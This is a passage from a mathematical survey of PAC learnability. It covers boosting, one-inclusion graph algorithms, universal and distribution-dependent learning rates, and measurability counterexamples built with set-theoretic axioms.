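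Chan makes the held-out sample large enough, of the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ), to separate good hypotheses from bad ones. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, some hypothesis with error at most ε/2 misclassifies at most a fraction 4ε/6 of the held-out points, and every hypothesis with error above ε misclassifies at least a fraction 5ε/6. The hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on those points then has error at most ε. Including the chance of failure in the earlier step, the total probability of failure is at most δ.

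The learner cannot use the training samples to choose the best hypothesis, because if A is consistent, every hypothesis has zero error on its own sample. The held-out points are drawn after all the hypotheses are fixed, so a bound for one fixed event applies to each hypothesis separately, and we don't need uniform convergence.

This method can require many examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, Chernoff bounds on the binomial distribution give about 7,300 points for the held-out sample alone, whereas by the four-strip bound, 332 examples are enough for the smallest-rectangle rule without this method. But the method works for any class and for success probabilities other than 2/3. If each run succeeds with probability q, then (1/q) ln(2/δ) runs are enough. The method also works for one measure at a time, because every run and the held-out sample use the same μ.

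### Fixing epsilon

The corresponding question for ε is whether a rule whose error is always slightly below 1/2 is useful. An error of 1/2 is trivial, since tossing a coin for each point achieves it.

If we ignore running time, the answer follows from the 1989 theorem. When the VC dimension is infinite, F_n(ε) = 1 for every n and every ε below 1/2. So if some rule has F_n(0.49) < 1 at even one sample size, the VC dimension must be finite, and the class is learnable to any accuracy (given the regularity condition). Such a rule need only do slightly better than a coin toss under every measure, and only some of the time.

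This argument doesn't give a way to compute a good hypothesis. A weak learning algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, outputs a hypothesis that beats random guessing by a small margin, which may shrink polynomially with the size of the problem. Kearns and Valiant asked whether every class with a weak learning algorithm also has an efficient algorithm that can reach any error ε. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it does.

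Running the weak algorithm many times on examples from μ and taking a majority vote is not enough. The algorithm may make the same mistakes every time, and then the vote makes them too. Schapire instead changes the distribution between runs:

1. Run the algorithm on examples from μ to get a hypothesis h₁.
2. Toss a fair coin for each new example. On heads, draw from μ until h₁ classifies an example correctly, and on tails, draw until h₁ misclassifies one. Run the algorithm on these examples to get h₂.
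3. Run the algorithm a third time, using only examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, to get h₃.
4. Return the majority vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃.

h₁ is right with probability exactly 1/2 under the distribution in step 2, so h₂ can do better there only if it contains some information that h₁ lacks.

To see how much the vote helps, suppose that each hypothesis has error exactly α < 1/2 under the distribution that produced its examples. Let z be the μ-measure of the points that both h₁ and h₂ get wrong, and let w be the measure of those that only h₂ gets wrong. The filter in step 2 divides the measure of the points that h₁ gets wrong by 2α and the measure of the other points by 2(1 − α), so the error of h₂ there is

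z/(2α) + w/(2(1 − α)) = α.

The vote is wrong wherever h₁ and h₂ are both wrong. It is also wrong on a fraction α of the points where they disagree, which have total measure w + α − z. Solving the equation for w and substituting, we find that z cancels, and the error of the vote is

z + α(w + α − z) = 3α² − 2α³.

If three independent voters are each wrong with probability α, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3α² − 2α³. Schapire proved that the vote's error is no larger than this probability if the three errors are at most α.

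One vote reduces the error only slightly when α is close to 1/2, for example from 0.4 to 0.352. But we can treat the whole procedure as a new learning algorithm and apply the same construction repeatedly, which lowers the error to 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and 0.002. Starting from 0.49, it takes twelve levels of this construction to get below 0.001. Each level triples the number of hypotheses, so twelve levels can require 531,441. Once the error is well below 1/2, the number of levels grows only as log log(1/ε), and the total number of hypotheses stays polynomial.

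The filter could also take a long time if h₁ is almost always right, because the learner has to wait for an example that h₁ gets wrong. Schapire's algorithm therefore estimates the error of h₁ and returns h₁ if the error is already small enough.

The proof needs the weak algorithm to work under every measure. The distributions in steps 2 and 3 depend on h₁ and h₂, so nobody knows them in advance, and at deeper levels the algorithm filters already filtered distributions. A guarantee for μ alone would not apply to these distributions. Schapire writes that the construction "fully exploited" the distribution-free nature of the model.

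The equivalence can fail without this assumption. Kearns and Valiant considered monotone Boolean functions, for which changing an attribute from false to true never makes a positive instance negative. Under the uniform distribution, this class is weakly learnable in polynomial time but not strongly learnable.

Harvey's lecture notes give a simpler version that draws one sample and, after each run, lowers the weight of points the latest hypothesis got right relative to those it got wrong. If each hypothesis has weighted error at most 1/2 − γ, the majority vote of T hypotheses misclassifies at most a fraction e^(−γ²T/2) of the sample. For γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, 1,382 runs bring this fraction below 1/1,000, so the vote classifies the whole sample correctly. A bound on the VC dimension of such votes then limits the error on new points. The vote need not belong to C, so boosting generally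 gives an improper rule.

### What each parameter costs

One number is enough to define learnability, but the two tolerances affect the required sample size very differently. The four-strip bound on the sample size for rectangles is (4/ε) ln(4/δ). The table compares it with the bound we get by applying Markov's inequality, F_n(ε) ≤ A_n/ε, to the expected-error bound A_n ≤ 4/(n + 1).

| ε | δ | Four strips | Expected error and Markov |
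|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 176 | 799 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 351 | 1,599 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 360 | 79,999 |

In the bound from the strips, halving ε increases the required sample size about as much as dividing δ by 100. This is because the probability of missing a strip of fixed width falls exponentially with the sample size n, while the width of the narrowest strip that a sample reliably hits shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

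Every rule for a nontrivial class needs a sample size n that grows at least logarithmically in 1/δ. The lower bound at the start of this section requires (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, so n must be at least ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − ε)). Squaring δ doubles this minimum.

Using a single parameter for both ε and δ hides the difference between them. A learner who wants ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0005 has to set both to 0.0005, which raises the strip bound from 360 examples to 71,898. Bounding the expected error instead is no better, because the same expected error can come from frequent small errors or rare large ones. Markov's inequality has to allow for the worse case, so the resulting sample bound grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ).

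### Warmuth's conjecture

Markov's inequality gives only an upper bound, so a rule with a small expected error might do much better than this bound. The smallest-rectangle rule does, and Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the one-inclusion graph algorithm, a general method from the prediction model, does too.

The algorithm takes the n sample points together with the test point and lists all the ways in which concepts in C can label these n + 1 points. It links two labellings if they differ at exactly one point, and gives every link a direction before using the sample's labels. If the sample does not settle the label of the test point, exactly two labellings fit the sample, and they are linked. The algorithm then predicts the test point's label from the labelling that the link points to.

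If we hold out each of the n + 1 points in turn, the number of mistakes is the number of arrows that point away from the true labelling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that if C has VC dimension d, we can choose the arrows so that at most d point away from each labelling. By the leave-one-out argument, the expected error is at most d/(n + 1). Rubinstein (2006) notes that this improved on the bounds implied by PAC results by a factor of order log n. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves that the bound is optimal to within a factor that tends to 1.

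There may be many ways to choose the arrows. Warmuth asked whether every choice with few outgoing arrows also gives the best possible high-probability bound, in which the error is at most of order d/n + (1/n) ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) showed in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* that some choices do not.

Their proof is easiest to follow for the class that contains the empty set and all one-point sets, which has VC dimension 1. If all the sample points are negative, the sensible prediction for an unseen point is 0. But the bound on outgoing arrows allows one exception in each set of n + 1 points, so the algorithm may choose one point of the set and predict 1 there if all the others are negative. If the target is the empty set, each exception is a mistake, but the expected error is still at most 1/(n + 1).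 The question is whether the exceptions can be arranged so that they all fall on a few samples.

Aden-Ali and colleagues arrange the exceptions with an error-correcting code, rather than at random, which would spread them thinly over many samples. Let μ be uniform on the numbers 1 to 2n, and call a set of n numbers "bad" if its sum leaves a particular remainder when divided by 2n + 1. If the sample is a bad set, the algorithm predicts 1 at every unseen number.

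This never requires two exceptions in the same set of n + 1 numbers. If adding x to one bad set and y to another gave the same set, x and y would have the same remainder, so they would be equal, and so would the two bad sets.

For n = 2, the numbers are 1 to 4, and we can take the pairs whose sum is divisible by 5, which are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. After seeing 1 and 4 with the label 0, the algorithm returns {2, 3}, and its error is 1/2. After seeing {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} or {3, 4}, it makes no mistakes.

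In general there are 2n + 1 possible remainders, so for at least one of them, at least a fraction 1/(2n + 1) of all sets of n numbers are bad. (If the sample contains repeated numbers, the same construction works for smaller sets.) With 100 examples, the algorithm therefore has error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/201. A rule that predicts 0 until it sees a positive example has error above 0.4 with probability below 10^(−22).

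The full theorem covers any class C of finite VC dimension d on a countable domain, provided it has arbitrarily large "star sets". A set of points is a star set if C contains a central concept and, for each point, another concept that differs from the central one only at that point of the set. Intervals and half-planes both have arbitrarily large star sets. For every n and every δ from about d/n up to a constant, some choice of arrows, measure and target makes the error at least of order d/(nδ) with probability at least δ. (The printed theorem has 1 − δ here, but the proof gives δ, and 1 − δ would contradict the bound on the expected error.) Markov's inequality therefore gives the best possible guarantee, up to a constant.

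Some one-inclusion algorithms do achieve the optimal bound. For classes closed under intersection, such as rectangles, one of them is the rule that returns the smallest consistent concept, which comes from a particular choice of arrows. But we can't tell from a small expected error whether a choice of arrows is good or bad. Aden-Ali and colleagues trace the general concern to Lunts and Brailovsky, who observed in 1967 that a leave-one-out argument can give a sharp bound on the expected error while the error itself varies widely from sample to sample.

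Repeating the algorithm on separate samples and keeping the best hypothesis would help, but it multiplies the whole error bound by ln(1/δ), whereas the optimal bound only adds a term with ln(1/δ). *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) gives a better method, which trains the algorithm on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1 and combines the resulting hypotheses. It leaves out smaller values of t because the expected error at each t is about d/t, so including them would add a logarithmic factor to the average.

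With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of these hypotheses is at most 4.82(d/n + (1/n) ln(2/δ)). A majority vote is wrong at a point only if at least half of the voters are wrong there, so its error is at most twice the average. For d = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0005, about 1,190 examples are enough, while the bound from Markov's inequality requires nearly 80,000.

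## 1991 to 2026: weakening the demand of uniformity

The definition requires the same threshold s(ε, δ) to work for every target and every measure. If the threshold may depend on the target or the measure, or if the learner knows something about μ, some classes of infinite VC dimension become learnable.

### All subsets of the natural numbers

Let X be the set of natural numbers and let C contain every subset of X. This class shatters every finite set, so it is not distribution-free learnable. But the earlier argument about finite sets of whole numbers applies here too: the memorising rule learns the class under each measure separately, though no single sample size works for every measure. The rule is wrong at a number x in the target c only if the sample misses x, so its expected error is

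Σ_{x ∈ c} μ(x)(1 − μ(x))^n.

If μ is uniform on N numbers and the target is all of X, this equals (1 − 1/N)^n. For large n, that is about 0.37 when N = n and about 0.90 when N = 10n.

Learning can be extremely slow even under a single measure. Suppose the number k has probability 1/log₂(k + 1) − 1/log₂(k + 2). A sample of n examples contains at most n different numbers, and even the n most probable numbers leave out a total probability of 1/log₂(n + 2). So if the target is X, the error is at least 0.1 after 1,022 examples and at least 0.05 after a million. Reducing it to 0.01 would take at least 2^100 − 2 examples.

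### One known measure

Suppose instead that the learner knows μ. According to *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025), Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant first considered this setting in 1987, as a way around the computational hardness of distribution-free learning. In work published in full in 1991, Benedek and Itai showed that, if running time is ignored, a class C is learnable under μ if and only if it has a finite ε-cover for every ε > 0. An ε-cover is a set of concepts such that every member of C is within distance ε of one of them, where the distance between concepts A and B is μ(A Δ B).

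Finite covers are enough. Let N be the size of an ε/2-cover, and let the learner return the member that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. At least one member has error at most ε/2, and because the learner chose the cover before seeing the sample, a bound for one fixed event applies to each member separately. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, gives (32/ε) ln(N/δ) as a sufficient sample size.

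For the converse, suppose that C contains M concepts that are pairwise more than 2ε apart. For any fixed n sample points, there are at most 2^n labellings, so the rule can return at most 2^n hypotheses. By the triangle inequality, no hypothesis is within ε of two of the M concepts, so the rule succeeds for at most 2^n of them. If it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ for every target, then n ≥ log₂((1 − δ)M). When C has no finite 2ε-cover, we can always find another concept more than 2ε away from those already chosen, so M can be as large as we like and no n is enough.

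The class of all subsets of the natural numbers has a finite ε-cover under every distribution μ, for every ε > 0. For some k, the numbers above k have total probability at most ε, so the 2^k subsets of {1, …, k} form an ε-cover.

The "digit sets" are a class with no finite cover. The k-th digit set contains the numbers between 0 and 1 whose k-th binary digit is 1. Under the uniform measure, any two digits differ half the time, so any two digit sets are at distance 1/2. By the bound above, finding the right digit among the first million takes at least 20 examples when ε < 1/4 and δ = 0.05, and no finite number of examples is enough for all digits, even if the learner knows that μ is uniform. Kulkarni uses these sets to show that the class of all Borel subsets of the interval has no finite cover either.

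When μ is known, learnability no longer implies uniform convergence. Kulkarni's example is the class of all non-empty finite subsets of the interval, together with the interval itself, under the uniform measure. The finite sets are at distance 0 from one another, so two concepts cover the class, and a single example almost surely shows whether the target is finite. The memorising rule is consistent, but when the target is the whole interval, it returns a finite set, which has error 1.

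### Measures without atoms

The proof that classes of infinite VC dimension are unlearnable uses measures concentrated on finitely many points. A measure is non-atomic if every set of positive measure contains a subset of smaller positive measure. On the real line, this means no single point has positive probability. Vidyasagar asked which classes are learnable under all non-atomic measures, and Pestov answered in 2011.

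One of Pestov's examples is the class of all finite subsets of an interval and their complements. This class has infinite VC dimension, but a finite set has probability 0 under every non-atomic measure, so the learner can return the empty set if the first example is labelled 0 and the whole interval if it is labelled 1. The error is then almost surely 0.

Concepts that differ only on a finite or countable set are indistinguishable under these measures. Pestov's modified VC dimension therefore replaces the points of a shattered set with uncountable sets. It is the largest n for which there are n uncountable sets A₁, …, Aₙ such that, for every subcollection of them, some concept in C contains every set in the subcollection and is disjoint from the others. In the example it is 1. A value of 2 would require a concept that contains one uncountable set and is disjoint from another, but a finite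 set cannot contain an uncountable set, and the complement of a finite set cannot be disjoint from one.

If the modified dimension is infinite, C is not learnable under non-atomic measures. The proof in *PAC learnability of a concept class under non-atomic measures* (2010), an earlier version of Pestov's paper, puts a non-atomic measure on each of the sets Aᵢ and gives the sets equal weight. With 2n such sets, a sample of n examples falls in at most half of them, and the labels of the rest can be chosen by coin toss. Finite unions of intervals are still unlearnable, because the sets Aᵢ can be disjoint intervals.

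Pestov also proved the converse, that a finite modified dimension makes C learnable, but the proof assumes Martin's Axiom, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. The axiom is unnecessary if every concept in C is a pointwise limit of concepts from a single countable subclass.

### Thresholds that depend on the target

We can also let the threshold depend on the target while still requiring it to hold for every measure. Blumer and colleagues did this for finite unions of intervals and for convex polygons. For intervals, if we ignore running time, the learner can fit the sample with a union of as few intervals as possible. If the target has k intervals, the hypothesis has at most k, so both belong to the class of unions of at most k intervals, which has VC dimension 2k. The 1989 theorem then gives a threshold that depends on k but holds for every μ.

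The learner can apply this rule without knowing k, but then it cannot use k to decide when to stop. A target with a thousand short intervals may look like one with three until the sample is large.

As Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, report, Benedek and Itai proved in 1994 that a class is learnable in this sense if and only if it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. Both directions follow from results we already have, given the usual regularity condition:

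- Suppose C is the union of C₁, C₂ and so on, each of finite VC dimension. The learner returns a consistent concept from the first class that has one. If the target is in C_k, the hypothesis comes from one of the first k classes, and their union has finite VC dimension.
- Suppose a rule learns C with thresholds that depend on the target. Let C_n contain the concepts for which, under every μ, n examples give an error above 1/8 with probability less than 1/7. Every concept is in some C_n. By the coin-tossing argument, C_n cannot shatter 2n points, so its VC dimension is finite.

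The digit sets, which were unlearnable even under a known uniform measure, are learnable in this sense. The learner returns the first digit that matches all the labels. If the target is the k-th digit set, the probability that some earlier digit has error above ε but still matches all n labels is at most (k − 1)(1 − ε)^n under any μ. For the thousandth digit, 94 examples are enough at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

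The class of all subsets of the natural numbers is not learnable even in this sense. Suppose it were the union of classes C₁, C₂ and so on, with finite VC dimensions d₁, d₂ and so on. Divide the natural numbers into blocks, with d_i + 1 numbers in the i-th block. C_i does not shatter the i-th block, so there is a subset of that block that no member of C_i picks out. The union of these subsets, one from each block, belongs to none of the classes C_i.

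### Thresholds that depend on the target and the measure

The remaining option is to let the threshold depend on both the target c and the measure μ. Bousquet and colleagues argue that this is closer to practice, where the source of the data is fixed and the learner can collect more of it. A class is universally learnable at rate R if some learning rule has expected error at most a·R(bn) for every sample size n, where the positive constants a and b may depend on c and μ.

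For the two-point class {{a}, {a, b}}, the expected error falls exponentially with n for each fixed β = μ(b), but its largest value over all β falls only in proportion to 1/n, because the worst β changes with n. With 59 examples, the expected error at β = 0.1 is about 0.0002, roughly a thirtieth of the worst case.

Every class on a Euclidean space or a countable domain, among others, is universally learnable, meaning that the expected error tends to 0. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, for classes with at least three concepts and a mild measurability condition, the best possible rate is always e^(−n), 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Two games determine which rate applies.

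In the first game, an opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. After each round, some concept in C must fit all the labels so far. If the opponent has a strategy for continuing forever, C has what Bousquet and colleagues call an infinite Littlestone tree. If the opponent has no such strategy, the rate is e^(−n).

For example, let the concepts be the rays x ≥ t. On the real line, the opponent can always choose a point inside the remaining range for t, so the game never ends and the rate is 1/n. If x and t are natural numbers, the learner first predicts 0. Once the opponent answers that some x has the label 1, only the finitely many values t ≤ x remain, so the game must end and the rate is exponential. Both classes have VC dimension 1, so the distribution-free theory does not distinguish them.

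In the second game, the opponent names one point in the first round, two in the second, and so on. The learner labels that round's points, and the opponent survives as long as some concept fits all the labels so far. If the opponent can survive forever, the rate is arbitrarily slow. This happens with the class of all subsets of the natural numbers, since the opponent can name new numbers in every round.

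A class can have infinite VC dimension and still have an exponential rate. Suppose X is divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points, and C consists of all sets that lie within a single block. C shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and no sample-size threshold works for all targets and measures. But each target has finitely many points, so the memorising rule's expected error is a finite sum of terms μ(x)(1 − μ(x))^n, each of which falls exponentially in n.

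Universal learning at a fast rate neither implies nor follows from learning with thresholds that depend only on the target. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, the instances are finite sets of real numbers, and the concept c_y contains the sets that include y. A single positive example leaves finitely many candidates for y, so the rate is exponential. But any infinite collection of these concepts has infinite VC dimension, and C contains uncountably many of them, so C is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

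For the other direction, let C be the class of finite subsets of the natural numbers. C is countable, so thresholds that depend on the target exist. But Bousquet and colleagues' definition of realizability also allows targets outside C if concepts in C come arbitrarily close to them. Every subset of the natural numbers is then an allowed target, and the rate becomes arbitrarily slow.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, dropped realizability and measured how far the expected error exceeds that of the best concept in C. They found four possible rates. Finite classes have rate e^(−n). Infinite classes with no infinite Littlestone tree can get arbitrarily close to an exponential rate without reaching it. If the opponent can win the first game but not the second, the excess falls faster than n^(−1/2) under each measure, but no single faster rate holds for all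 measures. The remaining classes have arbitrarily slow rates.

Whether a learner gets the best rate depends on the rule it uses. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) shows that minimising mistakes on the sample can be arbitrarily slow for every class of infinite VC dimension, including the class of blocks above. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) studies whether good universal and uniform rates are compatible when the learner predicts numbers instead of labels.

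### Families of measures in between

Suppose the learner knows only that μ belongs to some family. Benedek and Itai conjectured that C is learnable under the family if and only if, for each ε, a single finite number bounds the size of the smallest ε-cover under every μ in the family. They proved this for a single measure. For the family of all measures, the condition is equivalent to finite VC dimension, since a class of VC dimension d has covers whose size depends only on d and ε.

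Kulkarni proved the conjecture for some other families, including mixtures of a known measure μ₀ with an arbitrary one. If the arbitrary part can have any weight up to 0.01, a class C is still learnable only if its VC dimension is finite. This is because, at weight 0.01, the error under the mixture is at least one hundredth of the error under the arbitrary part, and the definition requires success for every ε. If C is learnable under μ₀, however, infinite VC dimension can prevent learning only for ε up to 0.01, because the arbitrary part adds at most 0.01 to the error.

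The conjecture is false in general. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?*, credit the counterexample to Dudley, Kulkarni, Richardson and Zeitouni. The digit sets show how it can fail. Suppose the digits are independent and, in an order unknown to the learner, the i-th digit is 1 with probability 1/log₂(i + 3). For any ε, all but finitely many digits are 1 with probability at most ε/2, so the sets for those digits are within ε of one another. The number of exceptions is the same for every order, so one bound on cover size holds for the whole family.

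Now let the target be the digit that comes first in the order, which is 1 with probability 1/2. In a sample with r positive examples, the i-th digit matches every label with a probability of order 1/(log i)^r, and the sum of these probabilities over all i is infinite. So, almost surely, infinitely many other digits match every label in the sample, but each of them disagrees with the target on half of all fresh examples.

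Hopkins and colleagues ask whether a learner must in effect learn μ. In the distribution-free case, a class is learnable exactly when an unlabelled sample is enough to estimate the distances between all its concepts at once. For restricted families of distributions, they consider estimates that are accurate only on a part of C, which contains any given concept with high probability. If the learner knows which part it is and the covers are bounded as in the conjecture, such estimates are sufficient for learning but not necessary. They are necessary but not sufficient when the learner does not know the part.

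The digit sets illustrate the second case. The learner can estimate how often each digit is 1 and calculate the distance between two digit sets from these frequencies. The estimate for any fixed digit is probably good, but among infinitely many digits some estimates are badly wrong, and the learner cannot tell which.

A simple characterisation of the learnable combinations of class and family seems unlikely. According to Hopkins and colleagues, *Inherent Limitations of Dimensions for Characterizing Learnability of Distribution Classes* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2024) rules out a characterisation by any combinatorial dimension that, like the VC dimension, does not depend on ε.

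Particular families of distributions can still have a simple theory. In *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces*, Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich (2026) study instances with several coordinates, such as height and weight, whose dependence is limited. For a measure μ, let μ′ be the measure whose coordinates have the same distributions as under μ but are independent. They require that for every α > 0 there is a β > 0 such that, for every μ in the family, any set with μ-probability at least α has μ′-probability at least β. The family of all measures with independent coordinates satisfies this condition, as does any family of normal distributions of height and weight whose correlations are bounded away from 1 and −1.

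The linear VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest shattered set whose points differ in only one coordinate. Convex sets in the plane shatter any number of points on a circle, but on a horizontal or vertical line they pick out only intervals, so their linear VC dimension is 2. Holzman and colleagues proved that the probabilities of all events in a class can be estimated at once, under every family that meets their condition, if and only if the class has finite linear VC dimension.

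The condition excludes the measures that make convex sets unlearnable. For example, let μ be uniform on N points of a circle, no two with the same height or weight. Together these points have μ-probability 1 but μ′-probability only 1/N, because μ′ spreads the probability over all N² combinations of height and weight.

The estimator combines every height in a first sample with every weight to form a grid of points. If the sample is large enough, then probably any two events in the class that agree on the grid have a symmetric difference of small probability. The estimator chooses one representative for each pattern on the grid and estimates its probability from a second sample. The representatives form a finite cover of the class, so a learner can return the one with the fewest mistakes on fresh labelled examples. Convex sets are therefore learnable when height and weight are independent,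 even though the learner does not know the distribution of either.

Observed frequencies alone would not be enough. On an N × N grid, consider the sets that contain exactly one point in each row and each column. Their linear VC dimension is 1. Under the uniform measure, a sample of far fewer than √N points probably has no two points in the same row or column, so one of these sets contains the whole sample. That set has observed frequency 1 but probability 1/N.

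When the d coordinates are independent, a sample size of order (d²/ε²)(g + ln(1/δ)) is sufficient, where g is the linear VC dimension. With infinitely many coordinates, neither the linear nor the ordinary VC dimension determines whether uniform estimation is possible, and Holzman and colleagues leave open the question of what does.

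## 1980 to 2026: non-measurable classes and computable rules

The equivalence between learnability and finite VC dimension holds for classes that meet a regularity condition. The condition matters because μ^n assigns probabilities only to measurable sets of samples, and the sets used in the definition of learnability and in the ghost-sample proof need not be measurable.

### Bad samples without a probability

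The axiom of choice implies that the interval from 0 to 1 has a subset Y such that every measurable set containing Y has probability 1 under the uniform measure. The same holds for every measurable set containing the complement of Y. Y is not measurable, since otherwise Y and its complement would both have probability 1.

Suppose that C contains only the empty set and the whole interval. A single label identifies the target, but a rule could still return the wrong concept exactly when the first sample point lies in Y. The set of bad samples then has no probability either, so the inequality in the definition has no meaning.

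Pestov's definition of a learning rule excludes this one, because it requires the error to be a measurable function of the sample.

Blumer and colleagues accept any function as a rule, and so do Campos and colleagues, who use the outer measure of the set of bad samples instead of its probability. The outer measure of a set W is the infimum of the probabilities of the measurable sets that contain W. If W is measurable, this equals its probability. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls using outer measure the standard repair in statistics, where suprema over uncountable classes cause the same problem. Some measurable set that contains W always attains the infimum, so an outer measure of at most δ is exactly what the 1989 definition requires. The perverse rule fails because its bad samples have outer measure 1. The proof that the threshold form and the limit form agree still works because it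 only compares numbers.

The outer measure must be taken over the bad samples, not the good ones. *PAC Learning Criteria*, the documentation of a Lean library, requires the good samples to have outer measure at least 1 − δ. Under the uniform measure, the perverse rule passes this test because its good samples also have outer measure 1. *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* (Krapp and Wirth, 2024) avoids the problem by requiring a measurable set of good samples with probability at least 1 − δ. Its complement is then measurable and contains all the bad samples.

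### A rule that is always wrong

In 1980 Durst and Dudley constructed a class of VC dimension 1 for which uniform convergence fails, and in 1989 Blumer and colleagues adapted the construction to learning. It assumes the Continuum Hypothesis, that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the real line. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute this hypothesis.

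A well-ordering of a set is an order in which every non-empty subset has a first member. The usual order of the whole numbers is a well-ordering, but the usual order of the interval from 0 to 1 is not, because the numbers greater than 0 have no first member. The axiom of choice implies that some other order of the interval is a well-ordering, although nobody can describe one explicitly.

Under the Continuum Hypothesis, we can choose this order so that every point has only countably many predecessors. If some point in the original order has uncountably many, we take the first such point. Its predecessors form an uncountable set, which is as large as the interval, so we can match them one to one with the points of the interval and carry their order across.

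For each point y, the set I_y of points that come before y is countable, so its uniform measure is 0. Let C consist of all the sets I_y and the whole interval. (Blumer and colleagues used the complements of these sets.) Of any two concepts in C, one contains the other, so C cannot shatter two points and has VC dimension 1.

The rule returns the smallest I_y that contains all the positive examples. Such a set always exists, because only countably many points come before any sample point, so some point comes after the whole sample. The rule is consistent. If the target is some I_y, the hypothesis is a subset of it that contains every positive example. If the target is the whole interval, every example is positive and the hypothesis contains them all.

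Let μ be uniform and let the target be the whole interval. The hypothesis is countable for every sample of any size, so its error is always 1. The set of bad samples is therefore all of X^n, which is measurable, so the rule fails under both Pestov's definition and the outer-measure definition.

The ghost-sample proof breaks down because the event B, in which the sample misses an error region that contains many ghost points, is not measurable. With one example x and one ghost point x′, B happens if x′ comes after x in the order. For any fixed x, all but countably many points come after it, so B has probability 1 over the choice of x′. For any fixed x′, only countably many points come before it, so B has probability 0 over the choice of x. By Fubini's theorem, the two calculations would agree if B were measurable.

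### Pestov's reordering

Pestov pointed out in 2011 that a different rule learns this class. The rule lists the whole interval first and then the sets I_y in their order, and it returns the first concept that fits the sample. If the target is the whole interval, the rule always returns it. If the target is I_y, the rule can return only the whole interval or a set I_z with z no later than y, and there are countably many of these. The events in the ghost-sample proof are countable unions of measurable sets, so they are measurable and the proof works. The countable collection depends on the unknown target, but the bound on the sample size does not.

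The same idea applies to any class of Borel sets, which are the sets we get from intervals or rectangles by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. There are only continuum many Borel sets, as many as there are real numbers. We can therefore well-order the class so that each concept has fewer than continuum many predecessors. Under the Continuum Hypothesis, each concept then has only countably many.

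Martin's Axiom is a weaker assumption that follows from the Continuum Hypothesis but is also compatible with its negation. Under this axiom, a concept may have uncountably many predecessors, but the union of fewer than continuum many sets of probability 0 still has probability 0. Pestov used this fact to extend uniform convergence from the countable subclasses of C to all subclasses with fewer than continuum many concepts. Therefore, under Martin's Axiom, a class of Borel sets is distribution-free PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, with no regularity condition on the class. However, some consistent rules may fail, and the proof does not show how to construct a rule that works.

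Nobody appears to have proved this equivalence for all classes of Borel sets in ZFC alone.

### A counterexample without extra axioms

Pestov also asked whether ZFC alone is enough to construct a class of finite VC dimension with a consistent rule that is not PAC. Campos and colleagues constructed one in August 2026. They replaced the countable sets I_y with a chain of null sets (sets of outer measure 0 under the uniform measure).

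Let κ be the smallest number of null sets whose union is not null. A countable union of null sets is null, so κ is uncountable, and it is at most the continuum. Take κ null sets A_α whose union is not null, and well-order them so that each has fewer than κ predecessors. The construction then has three steps:

1. Go through the list, and for each α choose a Borel null set C_α that contains A_α and every earlier C_β. This is always possible, because the union of fewer than κ null sets is null and every null set lies in a Borel null set.
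2. Let Y be the union of all the sets C_α. It contains every A_α, so it is not null.
3. Choose a Borel set G that contains Y and whose uniform measure equals the outer measure of Y, and let μ be the uniform distribution on G. Each C_α then has μ-measure 0, but Y has outer measure 1.

The class consists of the empty set, the whole interval and all the sets C_α. These sets are nested, so the VC dimension is 1. If there are no positive examples, the rule returns the empty set. If all the positive examples lie in Y, it returns the first C_α that contains them, and otherwise it returns the whole interval. This rule is consistent for the same reason as before.

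When the target is the whole interval, the error is 1 if every example lies in Y and 0 otherwise. The set of bad samples is therefore Y^n, which has outer measure 1 for every n. To see this for n = 2, let B be a measurable set of pairs that contains Y². For each x in Y, the points x′ with (x, x′) in B include all of Y, so they have probability 1. The set of all x with this property is measurable and contains Y, so it also has probability 1. Integrating over x shows that B has probability 1.

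This result depends on the definition with outer measure, because the construction does not guarantee that Y is measurable. If Y is not measurable, the function is not a learning rule under Pestov's definition.

Campos and colleagues leave open whether another rule learns their class. Pestov's reordering supplies one, and in this case it needs no extra axiom. Let the rule return the first concept that fits the sample, with the whole interval first in the list, then the empty set, then the sets C_α in order. It is always right if the target is the whole interval or the empty set. If the target is C_β, there are two ways to fail:

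- The rule returns the whole interval, with error above ε. All the examples then lie in C_β, which has probability below (1 − ε)^n.
- The rule returns the empty set or an earlier C_α, with error above ε. Let D be the union of all such hypotheses. They are nested, so some countable subcollection has a union whose measure is the supremum of their measures, and each of the others adds at most a null set to it. There are fewer than κ of these null sets, so together they add nothing. (This property of κ carries over from the uniform measure to every μ.) D therefore leaves out a part of C_β with measure at least ε. The rule fails in this way only if the sample misses that part, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^n.

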